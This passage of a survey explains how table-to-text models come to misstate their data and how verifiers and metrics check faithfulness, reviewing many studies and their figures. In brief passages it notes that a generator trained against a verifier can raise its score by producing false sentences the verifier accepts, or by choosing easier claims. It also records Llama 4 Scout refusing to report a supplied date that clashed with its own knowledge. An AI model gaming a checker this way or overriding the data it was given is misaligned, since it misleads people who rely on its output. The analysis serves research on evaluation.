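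The second repair adds the missing examples. A script finds a column header that appears word for word in both the program and its reference sentence, then replaces it in both. "Highest attendance" might become "highest assist", with `argmax` now applied to `assist`. The replacement is either a header from elsewhere in the training set or a random string, which teaches the model to copy headers it has never seen. Each new sentence still matches its program, unlike the deliberately false sentences used in adversarial regularization.

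The two repairs helped much more together than alone. On altered programs, T5's automatic score was 41.8 with neither repair, 39.8 with only the mask, 47.8 with only the new data, and 59.6 with both. In the human check, the repaired T5 matched 71 of the 100 altered programs, up from 41, while its result on the original test barely changed.

Swapping headers may reduce fluency somewhat, because a random header often makes an odd sentence. "The highest assist", for example, is hardly English, though a crowd can be the highest of the season. Training on swapped examples alone gave the best consistency scores, but BLEU on the original test was 27.2, compared with 30.4 for ordinary T5. BLEU on the altered programs didn't change. The repaired GPT-2's sentence about the Scottish cup is an example of this awkwardness, with its phrase "the attendance with the highest score". Liu and colleagues acknowledge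 that unfamiliar headers sometimes lead to correct but clumsy sentences.

### Common names in place of the right ones

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2021) describe the *Black Ice* error in *De-Confounded Variational Encoder-Decoder for Logical Table-to-Text Generation* and attribute it to a similar confounder. "The United States" is more frequent in the training texts than "the United Kingdom" and resembles it, so a model can reach a low loss without attending closely to which country the table supports. Such habits can form easily on LogicNLG because its tables cover a narrow range of topics. By Trigg and Hougen's count, about 35% concern teams or players and another 25% concern competitions.

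The DCVED model has two hidden variables. One, the mediator, carries information from the table to the sentence and is trained to predict the names used in the reference sentence. The other represents the confounder and is trained to predict frequent names that are in the table but not in the reference sentence. In the *Black Ice* case, the first should hold "United Kingdom" and the second should hold the frequent alternatives.

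In ordinary training, the table can influence the confounder, so the model learns which misleading names usually go with which kinds of table. DCVED cuts this link. It aims at the probability of a sentence if someone had set the table from outside, written p(Y|do(T)):

p(Y|do(T)) = Σ p(Y|T, z) × p(z), summed over the values z of the confounder

The weight p(z) is the same for every table. To generate a sentence, the model draws ten values of z and produces a candidate from each, and a separately trained selector chooses one.

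Four raters judged sentences about 200 LogicNLG tables. They found 19.1% of the plain GPT-2 model's sentences faithful, 25.8% of DCVED's, and 30.8% with the selector, so most were still unfaithful. Fluency rose from 96.4% to 99.5%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from removing the confounder. On an automatic entailment score, GPT-2 reached 68.7 and DCVED without its selector reached 73.9, but a standard model with one hidden variable and no causal adjustment had already reached 71.8. In a smaller version of DCVED, dropping the requirement that the confounder predict unused names lowered the score by only 0.6 points. Unlike the hockey programs, the experiments included no tables altered to break a known habit, so the improvement could come partly from generally better sentences. Later systems did much better. *Loft* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) had its model write from logical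 forms that had already returned true on the table, and human judges found 75% of its sentences faithful.

### Words that neither the table nor habit explains

*Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) presents confident decoding, which checks word by word for places where language habits override the table. In one example, the WikiBio table for Frank Lino gives a birth date, a birthplace and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". A standard model called him an American criminal defense attorney, but the reference text calls him a captain in the Bonanno crime family.

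Tian and colleagues reasoned that a word is suspect if the model wrote it without drawing on the table and the word is not part of the usual sentence pattern either. They give each word a confidence score:

C = A + (1 − A) × B

A is an attention score between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the signal behind the word came from the table. B is the probability that a plain language model, with no access to the table, gives the word. In their data, A was about 0.6 to 0.9 for words that the table supported and 0.2 to 0.5 for stock words and unsupported ones. With invented values in those ranges, the score works like this:

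| Word | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Frank" | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| "born" | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| "attorney" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| "American" | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The method tends to skip low-scoring words in the reference texts during training, and it shifts probability toward high-scoring words during generation. If the only Walter in the training data is a pilot, the plain language model could learn "Walter is a pilot" as a stock phrase, so Tian and colleagues weaken the input it receives from earlier words that came from the table.

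On 500 WikiBio outputs per model, the method raised the share that human raters judged faithful from 79.6% to 86.8%. The raters also accepted claims that appeared only in the reference text, so this test was more lenient than a check against the table alone. Sentences became about two words shorter, coverage fell from 39.4% to 37.8%, and fluency stayed about the same. A variant that deletes low-scoring words raised faithfulness from 75.6% to 84.8% for a different base model, but reduced the share of fully fluent outputs from 95.2% to 89.6%.

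The last row of the table above shows a weakness in the score. A strong habit makes B high, so the words that the prior makes most likely also score high. The method's sentence about Lino ends "is an American", although the table gives only his birthplace. A high A can mislead too, since the model can attend to a cell and still misread it. Confident decoding is better at catching rare additions like "attorney" than at overriding a strong expectation.

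### Useful knowledge and harmful habits

The prior also supplies grammar and the meanings of words, so removing it altogether would not work. Ranking texts by the evidence term alone would favor strange wording that happens to fit only one table.

Changing one cell can show whether a model uses outside knowledge to interpret the table or, harmfully, to repeat what is usually true. If Dwight Howard's 17 rebounds become 7, a model that applies the definition of "double-double" will drop the term, while a model that writes it because Howard often had one will keep it.

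Researchers have applied this test to text generation by replacing names in the source. In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023), Axelsson and Skantze made two copies of each real graph, one with invented names and one with real names of the same type in the wrong places. The invented names prevent the model from relying on facts learned in training, and the misplaced names contradict those facts. Both copies keep the original structure so that errors caused by a harder input aren't mistaken for errors caused by the contradiction. *MemoReason* (2026) applies the same principle to longer documents by filling identical templates with real and fictitious facts.

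Whether a model should set aside what it remembers also depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first tested what each model believed, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 still relied too much on memory, and was about 31 points less accurate when the passage made an implausible contradictory claim than when it agreed. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it relied too little on memory, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the passage made a plausible contradictory claim. Contradictions had little effect when the task was only to extract a sentence from the passage, which is closer to reporting a table cell.

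### When the data contradict what a model remembers

Recent tests of data-to-text generation itself find only a small effect. Kochelka and colleagues compared real, altered and fictional versions of 912 sets of triples. Altered facts lowered the average faithfulness score by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5. The large models averaged 4.94 on real facts and 4.92 on altered ones. Individual failures still occurred. For example, Llama 4 Scout refused to give 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born.

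The triples may have rarely contradicted what the models had learned, since the models had learned little about these local Czech and Slovak facts. But the large models scored almost the same on triples they had classified as altered (4.92) as on those they had classified as real (4.94). Adding an instruction to treat every triple as authoritative changed the average by only 0.012.

The measured size of the effect depended heavily on the grader. DeepSeek V4 Pro's grades for the same texts gave a penalty of 0.177, more than three times the figure from the main grader, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also gave higher scores than human annotators did, by 0.35 points on real facts and 0.16 on altered ones. The 0.19-point gap between those two differences is larger than the penalty, so the true effect of the conflict is uncertain.

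Larger effects appear when a model has to do more than restate facts. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, asked 214 pairs of questions about a football database and a version with altered capitals, clubs' countries, players' birth dates and similar facts. Some questions need one cell. Others need a join, which means following a link from one table to another, such as from a player to the player's country. The hardest also require ordering, counting or comparing records, often over time. These are the percentages of correct answers on the original and the altered database:

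| Model | One cell | Joins | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 → 100 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |

The split between prior and evidence roughly predicts this. When a question requires reading only one cell, the evidence is so strong that a contrary memory hardly matters. With more steps, the evidence constrains the model less and memory has more influence. However, the gap does not always widen with difficulty, and the 19-point drop for GPT-5.4-Mini comes from only 14 questions.

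Wang and Liu did not ask the questions without the tables, so they could not establish which answers each model already knew. But many of the explanations they read for answers that changed cited real-world facts instead of the altered values. The models were small or inexpensive, and the prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. The results concern question answering, but writing a sentence that compares players across two tables requires the same steps.

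The wording around the data can matter as much as the data. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. But rephrasing the question, for instance as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", could change the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points in the same model, so one prompt can't establish how strongly a model relies on memory. The later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made Qwen3 models rely less on memory and one line of Ministral models rely more on it. Adding a fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim made every model more likely to follow the claim.

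Models can also fill gaps from memory when nothing in the input contradicts it. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one context that contains enough information to answer it and one that does not. Models answered when they should have declined more often than they declined when they should have answered, and these extra answers were closely associated with knowledge from training. The equivalent in data-to-text generation is an unsupported addition such as Dahlquist's band.

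Sometimes a reader would want the model to use its background knowledge to question the source. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, replaced the treatments in reports of medical trials with nonsense words, toxic substances and other unsuitable items. Leading models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and gave confident answers without warnings. Such answers are faithful to the source but possibly dangerous. A text generator could be both faithful and safe by reporting the value it received and separately noting that it may be wrong. If it silently changes 2013 to 1620, the reader gets the right date for the battle, but nobody learns that the database is wrong.

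## How do machines check a sentence against a table, and how often are they right?

A verifier can accept a false sentence or reject a true one. If researchers use it to train a text generator, the generator can keep making the kinds of errors the verifier accepts, and it learns to avoid the kinds of true sentences the verifier rejects.

### Looking facts up

Wiseman and colleagues checked basketball summaries by extracting facts from the text and looking each one up in the game's statistics. Applied to the medal table, this method extracts the triple (Mexico, gold, 3) from "Mexico won 3 gold medals." The triple fails the check because the table lists 2 gold medals for Mexico.

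Chen and colleagues point out that this fails on sentences that need inference. "Canada won the most gold medals" contains no cell value, so the extractor finds no triple to look up. "Colombia has 4 medals in total" yields the triple (Colombia, medals, 4), but no cell matches it, even though 1 + 3 + 0 = 4. The first failure is more dangerous in training, because the false sentence "Mexico won the most gold medals" also yields no triple, so a generator could make such claims without penalty.

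Extraction is also hard when every table has different columns. Dhingra and colleagues trained a network to rebuild WikiBio's tables from the texts, and its F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was only 35.1%.

### Matching words: PARENT

PARENT needs no extractor. It breaks the text into n-grams, which are sequences of one to four words, and compares them with both the table and the reference text. Its precision gives each n-gram g in the text a credit:

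credit(g) = 1 if g is in the reference, otherwise w(g)

In the simplest version, w(g) is the share of the words in g that occur anywhere in the table, so a text can earn credit for a correct fact that the reference omits. PARENT averages the credits for each of the four lengths, then takes the geometric mean of those averages.

Recall measures how much of the reference the text reproduces, weighting each n-gram by w(g), so leaving out an unsupported name such as "Silkworm" lowers recall only slightly. It also measures how much of the table's content appears in the text. The final score is the F-score of precision and recall. For Michael Dahlquist, BLEU ranks the sentence that puts him in the Grateful Dead first, while PARENT ranks it last. PARENT gives that sentence 0.76, compared with 0.82 for the one that stops at "drummer" and 0.84 for one that adds his birthplace from the table.

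The weakness is that w(g) ignores where in the table a word occurs. If the reference is "Mexico won 2 gold medals", the precision formula gives these results:

| Generated sentence | PARENT precision |
|---|---|
| Mexico won 2 gold medals | 1.00 |
| Mexico won 3 gold medals | 0.78 |
| Mexico won 9 gold medals | 0.50 |

The 3 earns credit because it appears elsewhere in the table, so PARENT penalizes a model only lightly for reading the wrong cell. It also gives little credit to a true paraphrase that shares few words with the table or reference. Dhingra and colleagues offer a second version of w(g), which estimates from the training data how often a word accompanies a table value. They say this version doesn't handle paraphrases either, and it can give credit to an unsupported addition that is common in the training data.

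### Running the sentence as a program

A semantic parser translates a sentence into a logical form, which a computer can then run on the table. The parser that Chen and colleagues built would handle "Canada won one more gold medal than Mexico" like this:

1. It links "Canada", "Mexico", "gold" and "one" to rows, a column and a number.
2. It combines these pieces into many candidate programs, starting with the simplest.
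3. A trained scorer ranks the candidates by how well they fit the sentence.
4. The top candidate runs on the table and returns true or false.

The resulting metric, SP-Acc, is the percentage of sentences whose top program returns true.

The calculation in the last step is exact, so mistakes come from choosing the wrong program. For "Canada won one more gold medal than Mexico", the right program subtracts Mexico's golds from Canada's and checks that the result is 1. Another candidate counts the nations with more golds than Mexico and also gets 1. If the parser picks this second program for the false sentence "Mexico won one more gold medal than Canada", the sentence passes. Such coincidences are hard to rule out because the parser learns from sentences without example programs.

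Unusual wording causes the opposite mistake, in which the parser misses the right program and rejects a true sentence. Badly formed queries also made Onderková and Dušek's Prolog check reject true sentences. Some newer verifiers have a language model write the check as Python code, but the code still has to test the right claim.

### Asking whether the table implies the sentence

An entailment model judges the table and sentence together, without writing a program. Chen and colleagues turned tables into text and trained a classifier on TabFact, a collection of true and false statements about Wikipedia tables. Their metric, NLI-Acc (natural language inference accuracy), is the percentage of sentences to which the classifier gives an entailment probability above 0.5.

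The classifier handles varied wording better than the parser, but it never explicitly does the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues describe SP-Acc as more sensitive to errors in numbers and NLI-Acc as more sensitive to errors in meaning. A generator trained only to raise its NLI-Acc could therefore still make many of its arithmetic errors.

Entailment can also reveal omissions if the check runs in both directions. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, turned each triple into a short sentence with a template and used an existing entailment model without further training. The model first checks whether the text implies each fact, which should catch omissions. It then checks whether the facts together imply the text, which should catch additions and contradictions. In one example, the source lists Blue Spice as a pub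 in the riverside area, and the text reads, "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The text fails the first check because it doesn't mention a pub, and the second because the source doesn't mention children.

On WebNLG, the method agreed with crowd workers' ratings 77.5% of the time. Dušek and Kasner reread 100 of the disagreements and sided with the method in 42. If that sample is typical and the method was right whenever it agreed with the crowd workers, its accuracy was closer to 87%.

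Dušek and Kasner tested the method against expert labels for restaurant descriptions. It was 97.8% accurate on one system's outputs but only 70% accurate on human-written texts, where it caught 62.5% of the faulty ones. Human wording varies more, and the model tends to reject loose but reasonable paraphrases, such as "cheap" for "less than £20".

*Data-QuestEval* replaces the entailment test with questions, such as how many gold medals Mexico won, and compares the answer from the text with the answer from the table. It can only catch errors that its questions cover.

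### Learning from manufactured errors

People rarely label enough wrong sentences to train a verifier, so researchers often make the errors automatically. DataTuner, a system from Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, includes a "semantic fidelity classifier" trained this way. A script takes correct texts and damages them in four ways. Applied to a short text about the medal table, it might produce these examples:

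| Label | Training text |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Canada won 3 gold medals. Mexico won 2. |
| Omission | Canada won 3 gold medals. |
| Repetition | Mexico won 2. Canada won 3 gold medals. Mexico won 2. |
| Hallucination | Blue Spice is a pub. Canada won 3 gold medals. Mexico won 2. |
| Value error | Canada won 1 gold medals. Mexico won 2. |

The classifier reads the data and the text and predicts one of the five labels. On new manufactured errors from four datasets, its F-score was 97% or 98%. On real texts, its accurate-or-not verdicts agreed with expert labels 87.5% to 92.5% of the time. Harkous and colleagues included many texts that the classifier had flagged, so this sample was probably harder than average. Hand-written rules did worse on the three datasets that had them, agreeing with the experts 73% to 88% of the time. On WebNLG, the rules accepted only 41% of the human-written references,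 partly because people write "UK" where the data have "United Kingdom".

The classifier probably misses some errors that differ from its training examples. The "hallucinations" it was trained on are whole sentences from other texts, which are much easier to spot than a band name added to an otherwise correct sentence. The value errors replace only values that appear word for word in the data, so the training examples include no wrong totals or differences.

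In *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025) kept the text fixed and changed the knowledge graph. If the graph contains only Alice's occupation, the text "Alice is an American writer" has a precision of 0.5, because the graph supports one of its two facts, and a recall of 1, because the text states everything in the graph. Since the graph is a list of triples, a script can calculate both values exactly. To corrupt a fact, the script substitutes a plausible value, such as another city for a birthplace.

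They used machine translation to extend the examples to five more languages, then trained a multilingual entailment model to predict precision and recall. They compared its scores with human ratings of 50 texts in each of four languages. For the F-score, the correlation was 0.70 in English and Welsh, 0.67 in Russian and 0.47 in Maltese, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. The annotators often disagreed with one another, which limits how high these correlations could be. Without the extra training, an existing multilingual entailment model mostly did much worse, although it roughly matched the trained version on one set of human ratings in Russian.

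A correlation of 0.70 makes the score useful for ranking texts, but not reliable for judging a single sentence. The test also covered only facts stated in a graph, so it doesn't show whether the score works for counts or sums.

### What a score can and cannot reveal

Chen and colleagues tested their parser and entailment model on pairs of sentences, one true and one false. Crowd workers wrote the false sentence by changing as few words as possible in the true one, for example by replacing "more" with "less". They had to use words of similar frequency so that a verifier couldn't identify the false sentence by odd wording. The parser was right on 60% of the sentences and the entailment model on 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

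Such a verifier also compresses the differences between generators. Let a be the share of true sentences it accepts, b the share of false sentences it accepts, and t the share of a generator's sentences that are true. The generator's score is

score = b + (a − b) × t

Suppose a checker accepts a share a of true sentences and a share b of false ones. With equal numbers of true and false sentences, its accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, so a − b is 0.30 at 65% accuracy and 0.20 at 60%. If the same rates held for generated text, a generator that went from never being faithful to always being faithful would gain only 30 points on NLI-Acc and 20 on SP-Acc.

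The scores are therefore poor estimates of how many sentences are faithful. The highest NLI-Acc in Chen and colleagues' experiments was 76.4%, but human judges found no model logically correct much more than 20% of the time. They still defend the scores for comparing models, because the scores were stable and followed the same trends as the human evaluation. Such comparisons are reasonable when a and b are about the same for every generator. A generator trained against the verifier can break this condition by switching to the kinds of false sentences that the verifier accepts, which raises b and the score while t stays the same.

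The sentence pairs can also test a generator directly. Adv-Acc is the percentage of pairs in which the generator gives the true sentence a higher probability than the false one. It doesn't depend on a verifier, but it uses sentences that people wrote, and the generator might never produce similar ones.

Another test measured how far common metrics fall when the text becomes false. Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022), in *R2D2*, started with the reference answers in FeTaQA, a dataset of questions about tables with full-sentence answers. They made a false version of each answer by replacing a name or other entity, so that an answer about Assyrian kings might give Erishum I as a successor instead of Puzur-Ashur II. They then mixed the false versions into the references in increasing proportions:

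| False answers | NLI-Acc | PARENT | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2 | 89.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 73.3 | 87.2 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| 50% | 61.2 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 98.9 |
| 75% | 48.6 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 98.3 |
| 100% | 36.2 | 79.2 | 84.4 | 97.7 |

BERTScore compares a text with its reference using numerical representations of the words' meanings. Even when every answer was false, it stayed at 97.7, because kings' names are similar in meaning and the rest of the sentence was unchanged. NLI-Acc fell by 50 points, which corresponds to an accuracy of 75%, but it still accepted more than a third of the false answers. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that swapping an entity doesn't always make a sentence false, so a few of those answers may have been true.

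Counting names found in neither the table nor the reference would have missed most of these errors. The share of such names rose only from 0.05% to 2.1%, because most of the wrong names came from the table itself. The test covers only wrong entities, and Nan and colleagues note that a more rigorous test would also include wrong relations.

### Language models that mark errors

A large language model can check a text against its data without special training. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, the prompt contains the data, the text and guidelines that define six categories of error. The model returns a list of the faulty passages, with a category and a reason for each. For "Mexico won 3 gold medals", it should mark the 3 as contradictory and explain that the table gives 2. Such a list is more useful than a single score for correcting a text.

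The study compared six models with crowd workers on weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The strongest models agreed with the workers about as well as the workers agreed with one another. One of these models, o3-mini, cost $3.60 per thousand texts, compared with about $500 for people. But only 45% of the 108 worker annotations that the researchers checked were fully correct, so the human standard was low. Of the 216 model annotations they checked, 49.5% were fully correct, though half of the 216 came from a separate task of finding propaganda techniques. Models that reason before answering reached 56.4%.

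Some of the models' mistakes were matters of convention, such as flagging a rounded number as misleading or putting a real error in the wrong category. Others were misreadings, such as wrongly reporting that the data had no wind speeds. The check of individual annotations also doesn't show how many errors the models overlooked. Marking passages can't capture omissions, since a missing fact has no passage to mark.

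Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Today's are much stronger, but the choice of judge still matters, as it did with the two graders that Kochelka and colleagues compared.

Models that do their own calculations when judging a sentence can also make mistakes. In *Trustworthy Language from Structured Evidence*, Trigg (2026) gave five large models, including GPT-5.1, a table and a correct logical form and had them write out each step of running it. They got 90% right on average, but only 85% for sums and averages. An ordinary program would run the same logical form without error.

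### Different verifiers, different winners

Trigg, Hougen and Bilal (2026), in *Logic-Level Evaluation of Logical Table-to-Text Generation*, found that the choice of verifier can change which model comes out ahead. Trigg's dissertation gives results for 15 models, each of which wrote sentences from 700 Logic2Text tables and logical forms. Besides SP-Acc and NLI-Acc, the comparison used TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc, two entailment scores from models built specifically to read tables. These are the models that came first, alone or tied, on at least one score:

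| Model | NLI-Acc | TAPAS-Acc | TAPEX-Acc | SP-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | **79** | 72 | 74 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77 | **76** | **82** | 61 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74 | **76** | 79 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75 | 75 | **82** | 59 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76 | 73 | 75 | **67** |

Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, ranked first on NLI-Acc and tied for second to last on SP-Acc. With 700 sentences, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, but the 11-point gap between Gemma and GPT-5.1 on SP-Acc is too large to explain that way.

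The verifiers' scores differed even more for particular kinds of sentence. For sentences about sums and averages written by the five large models, the average score was 27 on SP-Acc, 60 on NLI-Acc, 78 on TAPAS-Acc and 83 on TAPEX-Acc. For sentences about rank, such as "the second-highest attendance", SP-Acc gave the highest score, 66, while the other three ranged from 41 to 53.

To test the automatic verdicts, a graduate student checked 40 sentences of each kind from Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model. The student judged 36 of the 40 sentences about sums and averages to be faithful to both the table and the logical form, even though the sample deliberately included many that TAPAS and TAPEX had rejected. On such sentences, the model had scored only 30% on SP-Acc and 43% on NLI-Acc. Across all kinds, Trigg estimates that almost 45% of the sentences rejected by both TAPAS and TAPEX were faithful.

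For counts, the verifiers made the opposite error. At least one of the two accepted 25 of the 40 sentences, but the student approved only 20, so at least five acceptances were wrong by the student's standard. That standard was strict, since the student rejected even true sentences if they didn't express their logical form. These figures are rough because they come from one annotator and one model, but they suggest that training against such verifiers would discourage some correct sums and averages and let some wrong counts through.

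Accepting a sentence only when two verifiers both accept it would reduce false acceptances, but it would also reject more true sentences. The verifiers' rejections overlap little. Trigg examined two groups of sentences on which NLI-Acc and TAPEX-Acc disagreed most. Of the 23 sentences that only NLI-Acc rejected, 5 were wrong, and of the 38 that only TAPEX-Acc rejected, 21 were wrong.

A generator can also improve its score without reasoning better. When Trigg asked the models for a new sentence of the same kind but gave them no logical form, most scores fell. But the large models' average TAPAS-Acc score on sentences about rank rose from 41 to 65, probably because they could choose easier claims. "Canada won 3 gold medals" is easier to get right than a comparison between nations, and a verifier that checks only whether a sentence is true will accept it every time.

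## How often do current models misstate the data they are given?

In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) on QUINTD-1, a benchmark they collected from public data services. Song and colleagues report that the models' texts were generally fluent, but 76 to 86% contained at least one factual or semantic error.

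QUINTD-1 has 100 test inputs in each of five domains: facts about Wikidata entities, ice hockey game results, five-day weather forecasts, phone specifications, and time series from Our World in Data that need chart captions. The inputs range from about a hundred to several thousand tokens. The benchmark has no reference texts, so a person or a language model has to check each output against the data.

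### Newer models on the same data

Song and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and had GPT-5.1 mark the errors, with instructions to ignore omissions and reasonable rounding. These are the percentages of texts with at least one error:

| Domain | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 46 | 22 | 33 | 11 |
| Ice hockey | 73 | 40 | 47 | 26 |
| Weather | 99 | 98 | 92 | 49 |
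| Phones | 71 | 69 | 34 | 57 |
| Chart captions | 87 | 73 | 61 | 38 |
| Average | 75 | 60 | 53 | 36 |

Qwen3 8B is about the size of the 2024 models, and 60% of its texts contained an error. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found errors in 64%. Some of the improvement since 2024 may come from the change of judge, because Kasner and Dušek used human annotators and GPT-4. Judges can disagree widely within a domain. In Qwen3 32B's phone descriptions, GPT-5.1 found errors in 34% of texts and Gemini in 10%.

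GPT-4.1's poor result on phones comes almost entirely from claims it added. GPT-5.1 found a claim that the data could not confirm in 57% of GPT-4.1's phone descriptions, but a contradiction in only 1%. Contradictions were also rare in GPT-4.1's texts about Wikidata entities (0%) and hockey games (1%), but common in its weather forecasts (29%) and chart captions (21%), where a model has to select and summarize values from a long list of numbers instead of restating a few facts.

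GPT-4.1 is the newest closed model in this comparison, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The large models that Kochelka and colleagues tested in 2026 scored near the maximum for faithfulness, but the inputs were small sets of triples, which are closer to the Wikidata domain than to a five-day forecast.

### Does a larger model make fewer errors?

Larger models usually make fewer errors, but not of every kind. In texts about ice hockey, Qwen3 32B contradicted the data in 5% of texts, compared with 24% for the 8B model. However, the 32B model added unsupported claims in 45% of texts, compared with 20% for the 8B model, so its overall result was worse. Gemini's counts show the same trade-off.

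Older models also show that the benefit of size can run out. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned twelve models from five families and scored their texts with several automatic measures. To compare families of different sizes, they calculated how fast the score rises from the smallest model in a family to the largest:

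rate = log(f₂/f₁) / log(m₂/m₁)

On WebNLG, BART's entailment-based score rose from 0.289 to 0.417 as the model grew from 0.14 to 0.41 billion parameters, or about 27% per doubling in size. OPT, a family of models from Meta, rose only from 0.478 to 0.497 between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, or about 2% per doubling. Llama 2 scored 0.574 with 7 billion parameters and 0.569 with 13 billion. The smaller Llama 2 also beat the largest OPT model, so the choice of model family mattered more than size.

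### Training a small model on a larger one's texts

Song and colleagues also found a way to make a small model much more faithful without any human-written texts from the five domains. The method is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher":

1. Fine-tune Qwen3 32B, the teacher, on about 40,000 WebNLG pairs.
2. Take 100 inputs per domain that are not in the test set and make smaller inputs by keeping only some of the facts. A hockey record with eight blocks of data yields 2⁸ − 1 = 255 versions.
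3. Perturb some of the inputs, either by swapping values between similar records or by changing numbers in a time series.
4. Train Qwen3 1.7B, the student, on the inputs and the teacher's texts, using ordinary maximum-likelihood training.

For phones, the teacher did better without the WebNLG step, so they skipped it there. Averaged over the five domains, GPT-5.1 found these percentages of texts with each kind of error:

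| Model | Any error | Contradiction | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, untrained | 75 | 52 | 38 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, student | 30 | 17 | 11 |
| Qwen3 32B, tuned on WebNLG | 27 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 10 | 26 |

The student made fewer errors per text than GPT-4.1 in every domain except weather. It did so by adding fewer unsupported claims, even though it contradicted the data more often. The 30% figure also makes the student look somewhat better than it should, because Song and colleagues used test results to pick its best version for each domain. Gemini found errors in 43% of the same texts.

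The smaller inputs probably help because the teacher describes them more accurately, so the student learns from texts with fewer errors. Collecting more real data was less effective overall. A student trained on 500 real inputs instead of 100, with no smaller or perturbed versions, made 1.12 errors per chart caption, while the one trained on the expanded set made 0.36. Weather was a partial exception, since the 500 real inputs beat the combination of smaller and perturbed inputs, but not the smaller inputs alone.

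The student's forecast for Goulding, Florida, contains a typical misreading. It gives 7.46 °C and overcast clouds for 4 January, but the data list those values for 6 p.m. on 3 January. The student mistook the second reading of that day for the next day's weather.

Song and colleagues also had both judges rate coverage from 1 to 5. By GPT-5.1's ratings, the student matched or beat the untrained 1.7B model in four domains and clearly beat it on phones (3.85 against 3.20). On weather its coverage fell from 2.78 to 2.57, so a little of the improvement there may come from saying less. Another model did become more accurate by leaving things out. When they tuned the teacher on restaurant descriptions instead of WebNLG, its hockey reports contained no errors, but coverage dropped from 3.99 to 2.56.

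Three of the researchers also marked errors by hand in texts generated from 60 inputs. They found an average of 0.8 errors per text for both the student and the teacher, and 2.0 for the untrained small model. Song and colleagues chose the inputs to include every type of error, so the sample is not random.

### Statements that use the table's words but are false

Requiring a sentence to mention only what is in a table is much weaker than requiring it to describe the table correctly. For example, "Most nations won more gold medals than silver" mentions only things in the medal table, but it is false because only Canada won more golds than silvers.

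Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, measured the two separately in a task called Stat-to-Text. GPT-5.5 made up 100 tables on subjects such as healthcare and farming, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns. Four open models then wrote up to 20 statements about each table, using quantifiers such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". A quantifier relates two sets of rows. In "most people over 70 are retired", R is the set of people over 70 and S is the set of retired people, and the sentence is true if

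|R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

where the bars mean the number of rows in a set. In the medal example, R contains three nations and only one of them is also in S, which is less than half.

Each model then wrote a Python function to test each of its own statements. It saw the column names but not the cell values, so it could not tailor the code to the answers. Running the functions on the table gave a verdict of true or false. To check these verdicts, annotators judged 2,400 statements, taken from 30 tables per model. The last two columns refer to that sample:

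| Model | Tables completed | Mentions only table contents | True, by code | True, by annotators | Code and annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 100% | 48.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 96.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95 | 99.5% | 93.8% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B's output included nothing from outside the table, but only about half of its statements were true. A verifier that checks only for names and numbers that are not in the table would have given Llama a perfect score and ranked it above GPT-OSS 120B.

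When annotators disputed the code's verdict, it was usually because the code had been too strict: in 172 of 211 such cases, it had rejected a true statement. Some functions treated "most" as "all", and others rejected an "X or Y" statement when only one half was false. In at least eight cases, the function reported that no row broke the rule but still returned "false". The weakest model also wrote the weakest code, so the code exaggerates the differences between models, but the annotators ranked the models in the same order.

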